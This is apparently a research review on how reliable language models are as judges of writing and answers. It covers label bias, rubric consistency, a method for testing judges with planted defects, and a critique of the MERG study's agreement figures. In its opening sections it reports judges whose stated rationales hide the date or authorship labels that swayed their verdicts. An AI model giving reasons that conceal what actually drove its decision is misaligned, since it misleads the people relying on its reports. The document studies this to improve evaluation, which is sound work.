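GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when the first was labeled 2025 and the second 1950, and 42% when the labels were swapped. At least 30 of the 100 verdicts therefore depended on the label. Gemini's rate changed by 16 percentage points. On the stories, the date labels had less effect, but authorship labels mattered. Gemini chose the first story 83% of the time when the labels attributed it to a human and the second to a language model, and 61% when they were swapped.

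None of the rationales mentioned a label. They cited qualities such as clarity and completeness. A judge that relied on the date should have disclosed this, even if its reason was defensible, such as that a 1950 answer to a scientific question may be outdated. The prompt asked for only a brief explanation, which may partly explain the omissions.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, February 2026), a follow-up, tested six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Most rationales still did not mention the labels. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B were exceptions on factual questions, where they mentioned the date labels in 46% and 57% of their rationales, but the labels still moved their choices by 37 and 32 points. On stories, they mentioned the date labels in 0% and 5% of their rationales, and their choices still moved by about 30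 points.

These models are all old, so a current judge needs its own test. Whatever the result, it makes sense to remove names, dates and letterheads before giving the work to the judge.

### Fixing the evidence before the verdict

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tried to make the stated evidence determine the verdict. Their May 2026 method, Proof-Before-Preference, has three steps:

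1. The judge writes notes on each criterion and quotes the passages that support them. It gives no scores yet.
2. The notes are now fixed, and the judge scores each criterion from them alone.
3. The criterion scores are combined into a verdict, with a justification that may refer only to the notes.

The researchers tested it on five small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The judges compared pairs of summaries that had the same meaning but different wording. The researchers labeled one summary in each pair as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older kind of software. They first showed the labels the wrong way round, then revealed the correct ones.

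With an ordinary prompt, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts after the correction, although the summaries were the same. When told to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, they still changed 76% to 82%. With Proof-Before-Preference, they changed only 5% to 22%.

Much of this improvement may come from the judges calling more ties. When they saw no labels, they almost never called a tie with the ordinary prompt, but they called ties for 82% to 94% of pairs with Proof-Before-Preference. A tie was the right answer for these summaries, but anyone adopting the method should check that the judge can still tell good work from bad.

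Fixed notes can also be one-sided, or the judge can disregard them. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges listed the evidence for and against a claim before ruling on it, and they could rule that the evidence was mixed. On most of the claims where they wrongly took one side, their lists included evidence for the other, though this was less common with two open models. Evidence that a judge cites after stating what it knows about a field needs to be checked for the same problems.

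### How far rubric scores explain the overall verdict

When a judge scores several criteria and also gives an overall verdict, its users can check whether the two fit together without any help from experts. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, did this in September 2025 for judges comparing chatbot answers. Each judge scored correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict on a five-point scale. The researchers looked for the weights that best predicted the overall score:

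overall = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + b₃ × safety + b₄ × conciseness + b₅ × style + error

The unexplained share is the variation in the errors divided by the variation in the overall scores. It would be zero if the overall score were always the same weighted sum of the criterion scores. Feuer and colleagues also tried a more flexible equation, with curves and interactions between criteria, and used whichever equation fit better.

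The unexplained share was 26% for GPT-4o-mini and 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. For DeepSeek-R1-32B it was 71% with step-by-step reasoning and about 90% without. Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges were not following their own rubric.

That is probably true of the worst cases, but the measure can also penalize good judging. The researchers instructed judges to consider how much each criterion mattered for the kind of question. A judge that gave more weight to correctness in mathematics and to style in poetry would be following its instructions, but a single equation for all questions would fit its judgments poorly. The researchers also recorded "no preference" whenever they could not extract an answer, which adds random error.

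A judge's scores on the criteria can predict its overall score almost perfectly without being separate reasons for it, because the judge may base them all on one general impression. Averaged over the four judges, the correlations between most of the criteria were above 0.93, which could be a sign of this problem. The patent study calculated the overall score from the criteria, which guarantees a perfect fit but does not prevent the problem. A better check is to make the work worse on one criterion and see whether the other scores change. For example, mislabeling a patent's figures should lower the score for figures but not the score for claims.

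### What a judge registers but does not report

A model can score work inaccurately even when its internal computations contain information about the work's quality. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B score the SummEval summaries. They recorded each model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, just before it gave a score. They then trained simple statistical models, called probes, to predict the experts' scores from those activations, using 1,280 summaries for training and the other 320 for testing.

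The probes agreed with the experts better than the judges' own scores did in seven of eight cases (two models on four criteria). The exception was Gemma on consistency. On coherence, Krippendorff's alpha with the experts' scores was 0.50 for Gemma's own scores and 0.68 for the probe. On fluency, it was −0.42 for Gemma's own scores and 0.56 for the probe.

Alpha depends on calibration as well as ranking, so calibration may explain part of the fluency result. The experts gave most summaries high marks for fluency, while the judges' rubric asked for no formatting problems and all the summaries were in lower case. A judge that marked them all down for this would have a negative alpha even if it ranked them well. The probes also had the advantage of being trained on expert scores. To check for this, Haldar and colleagues fitted the judges' own scores to the experts' in the same way, which narrowed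 the gap but did not close it.

These results show that the information was present in the judge's activations, but not that the judge used it. The activations also don't provide a readable list of reasons. The automatic descriptions available for Gemma's most informative features refer to numbers and code rather than anything about summaries. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial judges. Still, the results suggest that changing the prompt or adjusting the scale can sometimes improve a judge's score without replacing the model.

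### A procedure for testing a judge

Anyone who can edit the work and rerun the judge can test whether the judge's reasons decide its scores. Li, Liu and colleagues published a large test of this kind in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (October 2026). They planted errors in 2,092 answers on subjects such as medicine and law, made polished and padded versions, and showed seven judges each pair of answers in both orders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate judge on 245 difficult comparisons, at 90%, but its accuracy was only 59% when the error was a missing qualification.

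Li and colleagues also checked whether the rationales for correct verdicts identified the relevant error. On the difficult set, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rationales did so 83% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash's did so 44% of the time.

A smaller test could use about 30 pieces of work like those the judge will score. The judge should first score each unedited piece five times, to show how much its scores vary when the work hasn't changed. Testers should decide in advance how many failures they will accept.

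1. **Plant a known defect.** An expert adds one error serious enough to change their own score, and keeps the style the same. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) describes useful checks for medical errors: the error should be of the intended type, could plausibly change the diagnosis or treatment, and should read naturally. It counts against the judge if the score falls by no more than it varies between ordinary runs, or if the rationale doesn't name the defect.
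2. **Remove the cited passage.** If the judge praises a table of test results, delete the table. If it cites a weakness, repair it. It counts against the judge if the score does not move in the expected direction, or moves no more than when someone edits an uncited passage of similar length.
3. **Restyle without changing the substance.** Roughen the prose of a good piece and polish a bad one, and have an expert confirm that nothing else has changed. It counts against the judge if a score for substance moves by more than its ordinary variation. A score for clarity may reasonably change.
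4. **Swap an irrelevant label.** Attribute the same draft to a senior partner and then to a trainee. Any consistent difference in scores counts against the judge, and more so if the rationale never mentions the label.

The planted defects are the most informative part, because the score and the rationale can fail separately:

| | Rationale names the defect | Rationale does not name it |
|---|---|---|
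| Score falls | The judge passes | Something else in the edit may have lowered the score |
| Score stays the same | The judge noticed the defect but gave it no weight | The judge missed the defect |

If a judge names the defect but keeps the same score, it may only need a rubric that specifies how serious such defects are. Giving the judge more knowledge of the field, or using a different model, may help if it misses the defect.

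When several good reasons support a score, removing one cited passage may leave the score unchanged even if that passage contributed to it. A better test removes the cited passages one at a time and then all together.

Thirty pieces are enough to identify a bad judge, but catching the defects in all of them doesn't prove that a judge is reliable. A judge that misses 10% of planted defects would still catch all 30 about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). Planted defects may also be easier to find than natural mistakes, so some of the test pieces should contain real errors that experts found in earlier work.

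The experts should also score some of the edited pieces, without knowing what has changed, because they too may write their rationales after deciding, and the criteria they state do not always predict their scores. An attorney who rejects the battery draft because of its wiring should accept it once the wiring is corrected, unless it has other serious faults. If the attorney still rejects it and can't name another fault, the wiring was not the real reason, and the judge should not lose marks for failing to mention it.

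## Prompting the judge with domain knowledge, and what that does to agreement

A judge that misses the wiring error in the battery draft may still be able to explain how batteries work, just as GPT-4 in 2023 accepted wrong answers to problems it could solve when asked separately. A possible remedy is to have the judge write out relevant domain knowledge before it scores anything. Song, Zheng and Xu tried this in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (March 2026), and agreement among their three judges fell. They conclude that the earlier agreement was shallow. They may be right, but the method also gave each judge a different rubric, which could have lowered agreement by itself.

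### The four steps

The method is called MERG, for Metacognitive Enhanced Rubric Generation. Each judge works through it alone:

1. The judge reads the writing task, but not yet the text it will score. It states what it knows about this kind of work, including the standards of the genre, the knowledge the field requires, and the signs of excellent, good and poor work.
2. It lists its likely biases, such as a liking for length or formatting, and what it might overlook. It also plans how to counter each bias.
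3. It writes a rubric with exactly five weighted dimensions specific to the task. For each one, it describes what would earn 2, 5, 8 and 10 out of 10.
4. It reads the text and scores each dimension separately, citing passages as evidence. It checks whether the biases it listed have influenced the scores, then takes the weighted average.

For a Gothic horror story, one such rubric had dimensions for psychological ambiguity and restraint in revelation. All the knowledge comes from the judge model, so it may be wrong or incomplete. The method uses three to four times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as ordinary judging. But the first three steps depend only on the task, so one rubric can serve many texts, which cuts the overhead to about 30%.

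### Agreement with the ordinary rubric

Song and colleagues first measured agreement without the method. Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 scored texts that 32 models wrote for 100 tasks, such as pitch decks, patent disclosures and fiction. Each judge scored the texts at 11 settings of temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, for 105,600 evaluations in all.

The tasks came from *WritingBench* (Wu, Mei and colleagues, 2025), which used a language model to write five criteria for each task, with descriptions of what earns each score. In the paper's own tests, judgments made with these criteria agreed with people's 83% of the time, compared with 65% and 59% for two sets of fixed criteria. The three ordinary judges in the 2026 study therefore already shared a rubric tailored to each task. MERG replaced it with three separate rubrics.

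The judges ranked the 32 models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99. They agreed less on individual texts, where two judges' scores for one model's texts correlated at 0.72 on average. The intraclass correlation for absolute agreement was slightly lower, at 0.67, because some judges scored more generously than others.

Song and colleagues call this gap a paradox, but the averaging effect described earlier explains much of it. If errors of about one point on single texts are independent, the average over 100 texts is off by only about 0.1. The models' averages ranged from 1.2 to 7.8 out of 10, so errors of 0.1 would hardly change the ranking. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) warns that including systems of widely varying quality can inflate such correlations even when a judge can't separate the best ones. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, 2025) found that judges using a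 single reference model rank systems well only within certain ranges of ability, even when the overall correlation is high.

Agreement was also lower on better work. Across the 32 models, the correlation between average score and agreement was −0.51. Song and colleagues explain that weak texts have obvious flaws, but judges fall back on surface features when texts are strong. The pattern was similar in *Autorubric* (2026), where Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash checked reports by three research systems against a list of criteria. Their kappa was 0.65 for the weakest system and 0.40 for the top-ranked one.

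A simpler possible cause is that scores for strong work bunch together. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested this in August with GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 as judges of exam answers. On questions with no published rubric, the intraclass correlation was only 0.47, against at least 0.94 elsewhere. But the judges' scores for the same answer were no further apart than on most other questions. The correlation was low because the judges gave all the answers nearly the same mark.

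Bunching would also explain an exception in the 2026 writing data. At temperature zero, agreement was lowest on texts by the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B without instruction training. Its texts averaged 1.2, so most of their scores must have been close to the bottom of the scale. Song and colleagues suggest instead that the texts were so incoherent that the judges disagreed about how to penalize them.

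### Agreement with the full method

Song and colleagues applied all four steps only to texts by the two highest-scoring models. The table gives the average correlation between two judges.

| Texts written by | Shared WritingBench rubric | Full method |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.67 | 0.53 |

The judges often gave the same text very different scores. On DeepSeek-R1's 100 texts, Gemini's scores averaged 9.0, Claude's 7.1 and GPT's 6.9. The highest and lowest scores for a text differed by more than 2 points in 78 cases and by more than 4 points in 19.

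The effect varied by field. Agreement rose by 0.22 in education and 0.27 in academic writing and fell by 0.06 in literature, with finance and politics in between. The paper's abstract gives the two increases as 22% and 27%, but they are differences between correlations, and a 22% rise from 0.64 would be only 0.14.

Song and colleagues infer that the judges had previously agreed because they all rewarded professional formatting, a confident tone and suitable length. Stating their knowledge made the judges look for deeper flaws, which are harder to detect and which each judge weighs differently. In fields with settled standards, such as education, stating this knowledge increased their agreement. The researchers argue that this pattern rules out random noise, because noise would have lowered agreement in every field.

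For several documents in the study, a judge caught a serious error after writing out domain knowledge. But the overall fall in agreement cannot show whether the scores became more accurate, because no human scored any of the documents.

### Why less agreement could mean better or worse judging

A simple model makes the difficulty clear. Suppose all the judges are equally good, and that their scores reflect the quality of the work, habits they share, and independent errors. Then:

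agreement between judges = q² + h

Here q is each judge's correlation with true quality, and h is the agreement that comes from shared habits, such as rewarding polish. The fall from 0.64 to 0.43 on DeepSeek-R1's texts fits two opposite accounts:

| | q before | h before | q after | h after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging improved | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| Judging got worse | 0.80 | 0 | 0.66 | 0 |

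In the first case, the judges drop a shared habit and their scores follow quality much more closely. In the second case, the judges had no such habit, and the method only made their scores less accurate. We could distinguish the two cases by comparing the judges' scores with expert scores, but not by measuring agreement among the judges.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from elsewhere that h can be large. It compared five judges, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, with three human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. In ratings of how acceptable the language was, the average correlation was 0.36 between judges and 0.36 between humans, but only 0.21 between a judge and a human.

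The same model gives a rough estimate of how much of the judges' agreement people did not share. If we treat what the human raters have in common as quality, q is 0.21 ÷ √0.36, or about 0.35. Then q² is 0.12, so about two thirds of the judges' agreement came from something else. When the question was whether answers met the task's checkable requirements, the same calculation gives less than a third. The human raters weren't specialists, and the data don't show what the judges' extra agreement was about. Still, there is good reason to suspect that judges share habits that people lack.

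Judges can also come to agree more with each other without agreeing more with experts. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) fixed their hypotheses in advance and ran a test in October with five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the criteria on which the judges disagreed most. On the SummEval news summaries, Krippendorff's alpha among the judges rose by 0.07, but their agreement with the expert ratings did not detectably change. Clearer wording may have led all the judges to the same interpretation, though not necessarily the experts'. On medical conversations and chat dialogues, the edits had no clear effect on either kind of agreement.

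### The judges also had different rubrics

Under the full method, each judge wrote out its domain knowledge and chose its own five scoring dimensions. One judge might score a pitch deck on market size and storytelling while another scored it on regulation and finances. Their totals could differ even if they agreed about every fact in the deck.

Song and colleagues tested this by having the judges share more and more of the rubric:

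| What the judges shared | DeepSeek-R1's texts | Qwen3-235B's texts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| The names of the five dimensions | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| A full rubric written by Claude | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Identical rubrics, reused throughout | 0.59 | 0.59 |

Sharing only the names more than doubled the agreement, bringing it close to the ordinary rubric's 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1's texts and slightly above its 0.67 for Qwen's, even though the judges shared no knowledge and no descriptions of what earns each score. The full rubric added almost nothing. Its figures cover only Gemini and GPT, because Claude wrote the rubric, and those two judges had already reached 0.59 and 0.68 with the names alone.

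These results suggest that the choice of dimensions, rather than the stated knowledge, caused most of the fall. Song and colleagues draw a different conclusion. They say that the shared names force the judges back into shared surface habits, and that rubric structure accounts for about 62% of all agreement between judges. They get this figure from the rise in average agreement from about 0.24 to 0.62:

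(0.62 − 0.24) ÷ 0.62 ≈ 0.61

But a correlation does not divide naturally into shares. The same calculation with squared correlations, which measure shared variation, would give about 85%. More importantly, graders have to score the same things before their agreement can mean much. Attorneys who each chose their own five criteria for a patent would probably disagree more too, but that would not make their agreement on a common set of criteria an illusion. The experiment shows that these judges agree much less when they choose their own dimensions, but not whether they score shared dimensions by substance or by polish.

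Other work suggests that changing the rubric can by itself change scores. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) had a model write rubrics for programming tasks. They treat raw scores as comparable only under the same rubric, because rubrics written separately may test for different requirements. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) applied two rubrics for the same quality to the same 199 hints from an AI assistant. The two sets of scores correlated at only 0.13, whereas a judge that repeated its scoring correlated with itself at 0.67. A judge that ran MERG twice and wrote a new rubric each time might therefore disagree with itself considerably.

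Different rubrics could also produce the pattern across fields. Education and academic writing have well-known conventions, so three models may write similar rubrics for a lesson plan but different ones for a horror story. Agreement would then hold up better in education even if no judge read more deeply than before. As Song and colleagues argue, the pattern is evidence against uniform noise, but it is not evidence against this explanation.

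A rubric written from a model's own knowledge may also miss what a person would look for. *RubricBench* (2026) compared model-written rubrics with human ones, and even the best method recovered only 53.8% of the human criteria. In one example, the request was not feasible. The human rubric required the answer to acknowledge this, while the model's rubric checked for particular software libraries.

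Judges can also agree closely without shared criteria. In a second experiment, Lin removed the criteria from exam questions but left the official answers, and the judges' intraclass correlation stayed at about 0.88. It fell to 0.63 when Lin removed the official answers as well. That is still far above the 0.22 and 0.25 for judges who wrote their own rubrics, although exam answers are probably easier to grade and Lin's six judges were only two models at different levels of effort. Judges might agree more when they have no rubric than when they write their own, but the MERG experiments did not test judges without a rubric.

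### Figures that do not fit together

The main comparison and the rubric experiment seem to include the same condition, in which every judge completes all four steps alone. But agreement in that condition is 0.43 and 0.53 in one and 0.22 and 0.25 in the other, and the paper does not explain the difference. Agreement fell according to both sets of figures, but with the lower set it fell about twice as far on DeepSeek-R1's texts and three times as far on Qwen's.

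The results by field are also puzzling, because overall agreement fell by 0.14 and 0.21, but agreement fell by no more than 0.06 in any reported field. WritingBench has a sixth field, advertising and marketing, which the paper's discussion of fields leaves out. For the six changes to average −0.14, agreement in that field would have had to fall by more than 1.1, from a positive correlation to a strongly negative one, which is hard to believe.

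A better explanation may be that the overall figure also reflects how judges compare different kinds of writing. In this invented example, two judges score three lesson plans and three stories. The first judge's scores stay the same, while the second judge switches from a shared rubric to its own.

| | First judge | Second judge, shared rubric | Second judge, own rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson plans | 3, 4, 5 | 4, 3, 5 | 5, 6, 7 |
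| Stories | 7, 8, 9 | 8, 7, 9 | 5, 6, 7 |
| Correlation within each kind | | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Correlation over all six texts | | 0.93 | 0.38 |

Agreement improves within stories and within lesson plans but falls overall, because the second judge no longer scores stories higher than lesson plans. The paper's results by language are similar. With the full method, agreement on Qwen's texts was 0.61 in English and 0.64 in Chinese, but 0.53 overall. If this is the explanation, the lower overall agreement is weak evidence about whether judges can pick the better of two lesson plans.

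The figures may also come from separate runs, or from too few texts. If the 100 tasks are spread across fields as in the full WritingBench, only about 12 are in education. A correlation of 0.60 from 12 texts has a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.87. Averaging over several pairs of judges narrows this somewhat, but a rise of 0.22 could still easily be due to chance.

### How to separate knowledge from the rubric

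The baseline results, which cover 32 models, are the firmest part of the study. They show that judges can agree almost perfectly about which model writes best while agreeing only moderately about individual texts. The rubric experiment shows that scores are not interchangeable when each judge writes its own rubric, so a company that adopts this method should use one rubric per task for every draft and every judge.

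To find out what the knowledge itself does, an experiment would have to vary it separately from the rubric. That takes four conditions, and the published results cover three of them at least roughly:

| | Judges share dimensions | Each judge chooses its own |
|---|---|---|
| No stated knowledge | 0.64, 0.67 | not tested |
| Stated knowledge | 0.54, 0.70 | 0.43, 0.53 or 0.22, 0.25 |

When judges share dimensions, agreement is 0.10 lower with stated knowledge than without it for DeepSeek-R1's texts, and 0.03 higher for Qwen's. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the shared dimensions differed between the two conditions and the judges who stated their knowledge had also listed their biases. The study lacks a condition in which each judge writes a five-part rubric without first stating what it knows. If agreement were also low there, separate rubrics would be enough to explain the fall.

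Researchers should have each judge write its rubric several times to measure how consistent the judge is. They should also report agreement within each field and the spread of scores, because bunched scores alone could lower a correlation. Gemini's scores averaged 9.0 under the full method, which suggests that bunching may have lowered its correlation.

The experiment also needs at least three experts in each field to score the same texts independently. Some studies that supply knowledge to the judge, such as *SurveyLens* (2026), include expert judgments for comparison. If stating its knowledge helps a judge, its scores should move closer to the experts' under a fixed rubric, whether or not the judges agree more with one another. The planted errors and restyled drafts described earlier would be a further check.

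## What judges cite once they have stated what they know

The judges' explanations might show whether they found real faults after writing out their domain knowledge, which agreement figures cannot show. Song and colleagues quote what Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 wrote about five documents after using the full method. The last column gives the three judges' average scores on individual criteria under ordinary scoring, where the appendix includes them.

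| Document | Claude | Gemini | GPT | Ordinary scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture sales copy | 8.3 | 8.4 | 8.4 | Brand 9.3, persuasion 9.3, technical accuracy 4.7 |
| Film critique | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.8 | Not given |
| Games-company report | 4.5 | 4.6 | 4.7 | Financial accuracy 5.0 |
| Patent disclosure | 6.4 | 10.0 | 3.2 | Structure 8.0, content extraction 7.7 |
| Pitch deck | 6.5 | 9.9 | 3.7 | Strategy 8.7, professionalism 8.7, financial credibility 7.3 |

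Song and colleagues chose five cases to range from near-perfect agreement to extreme disagreement, so the cases cannot show how common either is. Gemini gave a higher score than both other judges to 90% of DeepSeek-R1's 100 texts, but it did not give the highest score to any of the three documents on which the judges agreed. No expert checked the faults that the judges cited, and readers cannot check them because the appendix does not reproduce the documents.

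There is even less evidence about the reasons the judges gave earlier, under ordinary scoring. That scoring used the WritingBench method, in which Wu and colleagues ask for a written justification with every score, but Song and colleagues quote only two of these justifications, both on the pitch deck. They also report that in every case the judges agreed more closely under ordinary scoring than under the full method. That would be remarkable for the furniture copy, where the highest and lowest scores under the full method were only 0.12 points apart. An ordinary total is the average of five whole-number scores, so it moves in steps of 0.2, and the judges could have agreed more closely only by giving identical totals.

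### Similar scores, but not always for the same reasons

The report on a games company's overseas business is the most convincing case. All three judges objected that it contained invented figures. Claude noted that the report quoted quarterly revenue and growth correctly from the source document but made up overseas data. GPT listed invented regional revenue shares and player numbers for single games, and criticized the report for not labeling them as estimates. These accusations are specific enough that anyone with the source document could check them.

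Even here, the matching totals depended on how the judges weighted the fault. Gemini gave the report 3.0 on two dimensions that together made up 75% of its rubric. For the total to reach 4.6, its average on the rest must have been about 9.4:

0.75 × 3.0 + 0.25 × 9.4 = 4.6

If Gemini had weighted its five dimensions equally, the same scores would have totaled about 6.8. Gemini would still have cited the same fault, but it would no longer have agreed with the other two judges.

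It is also unclear how much it helped the judges to state what they knew. Under ordinary scoring, they gave the report only 5.0 for financial accuracy. Song and colleagues suggest that its professional formatting had partly hidden the problem, but a score that low may mean the judges had already noticed it.

The film critique compared two Chinese television crime dramas. Song and colleagues report that all three judges identified the same critical error, but the quotations they provide support this for at most two. Claude wrote that the critique called the character Liu Huaqiang "Li Tianzhu". Gemini mentioned a basic factual error about a main character, presumably the same error. The passage quoted from GPT doesn't mention a name. GPT objected that the critique made general claims without describing particular scenes, which Claude also criticized. GPT may have mentioned the name elsewhere,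 but the quotations suggest that it gave nearly the same score as Gemini for a different reason.

The quoted comments on the furniture copy contradict each other. Gemini gave it 4.0 on one dimension because the writer had not cleared up a confusion between mahogany and redwood. Claude praised its "material expertise" but criticized it for not distinguishing between the company's sub-brands. GPT called its description of the materials detailed and credible. If the copy did confuse the two woods, two of the three judges praised the part that was wrong.

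Song and colleagues nevertheless present this as a case where stated knowledge led all three judges to identify a weakness that ordinary scoring had not penalized. But the ordinary judges gave the copy 4.7 for technical accuracy and 9.3 for brand and persuasion, which suggests that they had penalized it. The confusion may also have come from the brief. In the Chinese furniture trade, "redwood" usually translates *hongmu*, a group of tropical hardwoods that includes rosewood, and dictionaries sometimes translate *hongmu* as "mahogany". A furniture specialist could say whether the copy would mislead a buyer.

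### The patent disclosure

In a patent disclosure, an inventor explains an invention to the attorney who will draft the application. DeepSeek-R1 wrote this one from an academic paper. Claude and GPT both found that it misused zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove, for example, that they are over 18 without revealing their date of birth or anything else. According to Claude, the draft treated these proofs as a form of encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. Gemini gave the draft 10.0 and praised its "invented, credible, and specific details".

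Song and colleagues explain this split in two incompatible ways. In one part of the appendix, they say Gemini matched technical keywords without checking whether the draft used them correctly. In another, they say all three judges reached defensible conclusions, because a judge can assess a disclosure for either formal completeness or legal viability.

If the draft did confuse proofs with encryption, the first explanation is much closer to the truth. A disclosure has to get the technology right whichever of the two an assessor cares about. Nanjing Medical University's disclosure template, *专利申请技术交底书*, tells inventors to write so that a technician in the field could carry out the invention, and a technician could not encrypt anything with a zero-knowledge proof. Assessors might reasonably differ over how many points to take off, but none could reasonably give such a draft full marks.

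The made-up details are more open to disagreement. The same template does not require anyone to have built the invention, so a plausible example that goes beyond the source paper may be acceptable if the inventor confirms it. Made-up revenue figures for a real company are never acceptable, which may be why Gemini condemned made-up details in the games report and praised them here.

The quotations still don't prove "keyword matching". Gemini evidently rewarded specific detail, but it may have missed the misuse, or noticed it and given it no weight. The editing test described earlier could help if the tester added a second serious technical error and checked whether the score fell, because correcting the passage could not raise a score of 10.0.

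GPT's score of 3.2 doesn't match its explanation, which describes the draft as slightly above medium, with good structure and obvious flaws. On the method's ten-point scale, 2 is poor and 5 is adequate, so 3.2 is closer to poor. It would be just above the middle of a five-point scale, so GPT may have used one by mistake. Doubling the score to 6.4 would make it equal to Claude's and cut the gap between the highest and lowest scores from 6.8 points to 3.6.

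This is only a guess, and GPT clearly used the ten-point scale for the film critique. But Song and colleagues took the patent case from the texts on which the judges disagreed most, where such mistakes would be most common. Several such mistakes would also have lowered the agreement figures for the whole method. A second model could look for them. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) includes a prompt for checking whether a score is a reasonable numerical summary of its explanation, and GPT's 3.2 should fail that check.

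### The pitch deck and China's tutoring rules

Song and colleagues' first figure shows an excerpt from the pitch deck, which projects 300% annual growth in revenue from after-school tutoring for pupils from kindergarten to the end of high school. Under ordinary scoring, Gemini gave the deck 9.9 and praised its business formatting, and Claude gave it 9.3 and praised its professional tone. Song and colleagues add that all the judges missed China's 2021 "Double Reduction" policy, which had banned this kind of business.

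GPT must have given a lower score than the other two judges. Even if the two criteria missing from the appendix averaged a perfect 10, the three judges' average total would be 8.9, so GPT's total could be at most about 7.6.

More seriously, the judges quoted in the appendix describe a different company. Both Claude and GPT write that the deck is for a vocational-education business. They would probably not have described it that way while complaining about a policy on tutoring for schoolchildren if such tutoring had been its main product.

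The difference matters because of what the policy covered. The Communist Party and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued it jointly on July 24, 2021, with immediate effect, according to WilmerHale's *China Releases “Double Reduction” Policy in Education Sector* (2021). Its two reductions were in homework and in tutoring outside school. It applied to pupils in compulsory education, meaning primary and junior middle school (State Council of China, *China issues guidelines to ease burden on young students*). The authorities would approve no new agencies teaching school subjects in years 1 to 9, and existing ones would have to become non-profits, according to a summary by the Australian Department of Education, Skills and Employment.

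A for-profit company tutoring 13-year-olds in mathematics could not have continued as it was. Vocational education generally starts after year 9. *China/Education Commercial*, a report by Britain's trade department, lists it among the opportunities the policy left open to foreign companies.

Only a weaker version of the two judges' criticism therefore holds. Claude's version is more careful. It acknowledges that the company is in vocational education, but objects that the deck does not explain why the policy is no threat. Investors who had just watched the tutoring industry collapse would probably have wanted that explanation, but its absence is a gap in the pitch and does not make the business illegal, as the opening figure implies. GPT also objected that the deck did not discuss licenses for online teaching. That may be a better point, but someone who knows the licensing rules would have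 to check it.

Gemini, by contrast, credited the deck with turning policy constraints into a competitive advantage. The judges do not necessarily contradict one another, because the deck might do this with other education policies and never mention Double Reduction. Anyone with the deck could check in a few minutes whether it mentions Double Reduction.

The judges' financial criticism is stronger because it needs no knowledge of China. Claude and GPT both found that the deck's revenue per user did not fit its other figures. For example, a company that expects 200,000 users to pay 100 yuan each cannot also expect 50 million yuan from them. Under ordinary scoring, the judges had given the deck 7.3 for financial credibility, lower than for strategy or professionalism, so at least one may already have treated the finances as a weakness.

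### Did the scores become more accurate?

After stating what they knew, the judges cited an altered character, a misused cryptographic method and figures missing from a source. Such details are more useful to an author than praise for a professional tone, and people can check them. But more specific evidence does not prove that the scores were more accurate.

In *DramaGrow* (November 2026), Zhang and Su had GLM-5.2 judge AI-written Chinese dramas, both without a rubric and with a structured one that required it to locate its evidence. For comparison, one panel of five people chose the better of two versions of a drama, and another panel of five reviewed GLM-5.2's reasons.

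| | No rubric | Structured rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Passages cited per script (median) | 3 | 16 |
| Pairs where reviewers found the reasons reasonable | 17 of 32 | 30 of 32 |
| Agreement with the human panel's choice | 55.3% | 53.8% |
| Planted errors caught | 66.7% | 67.6% |
| False alarms on scripts without a planted error | 5.7% | 13.3% |

With the structured rubric, the judge cited five times as many passages and its reasons seemed much better to reviewers, but it was no better at choosing the version that people preferred. It may also have raised more false alarms, though the counts were small (14 in 105 readings, against 6). The reviewers assessed reasons for pairs that had split the human panel, while agreement was measured on pairs where at least four of the five panel members agreed. The structured explanations were also almost three times as long, which may have impressed the reviewers.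 Even so, these results are a good reason not to assume that a score is correct because it is well documented.

### A checklist for cited reasons

Four questions can show whether a reason supports a score. The first needs only the document, while the last needs experts.

1. **Is the passage there?** Software can search for a quotation word for word. *GRACE* (2026), a project on Canadian law, does this, but warns that a real quotation does not make the reasoning built on it sound. A complaint that something is missing takes more work. Before accepting that the pitch deck ignores Double Reduction, someone would have to look through all of it, including for other names for the policy.

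2. **Is the fact true, and does it apply here?** A real rule may not govern the case. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of a US court rule that sets a 30-day deadline. The rule exists, but another provision may control the facts. One way to test a judge is to change the facts so that its objection should disappear. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, gave judges answers that cited an outdated internet standard, then asked about a date when that standard was still current. In their pilot, one open model objected to almost every old citation whatever the date. The same could be done with two versions of the pitch deck, one for a company that tutors 13-year-olds and one for a company that trains adult electricians. Only the first should draw the objection that its business is banned.

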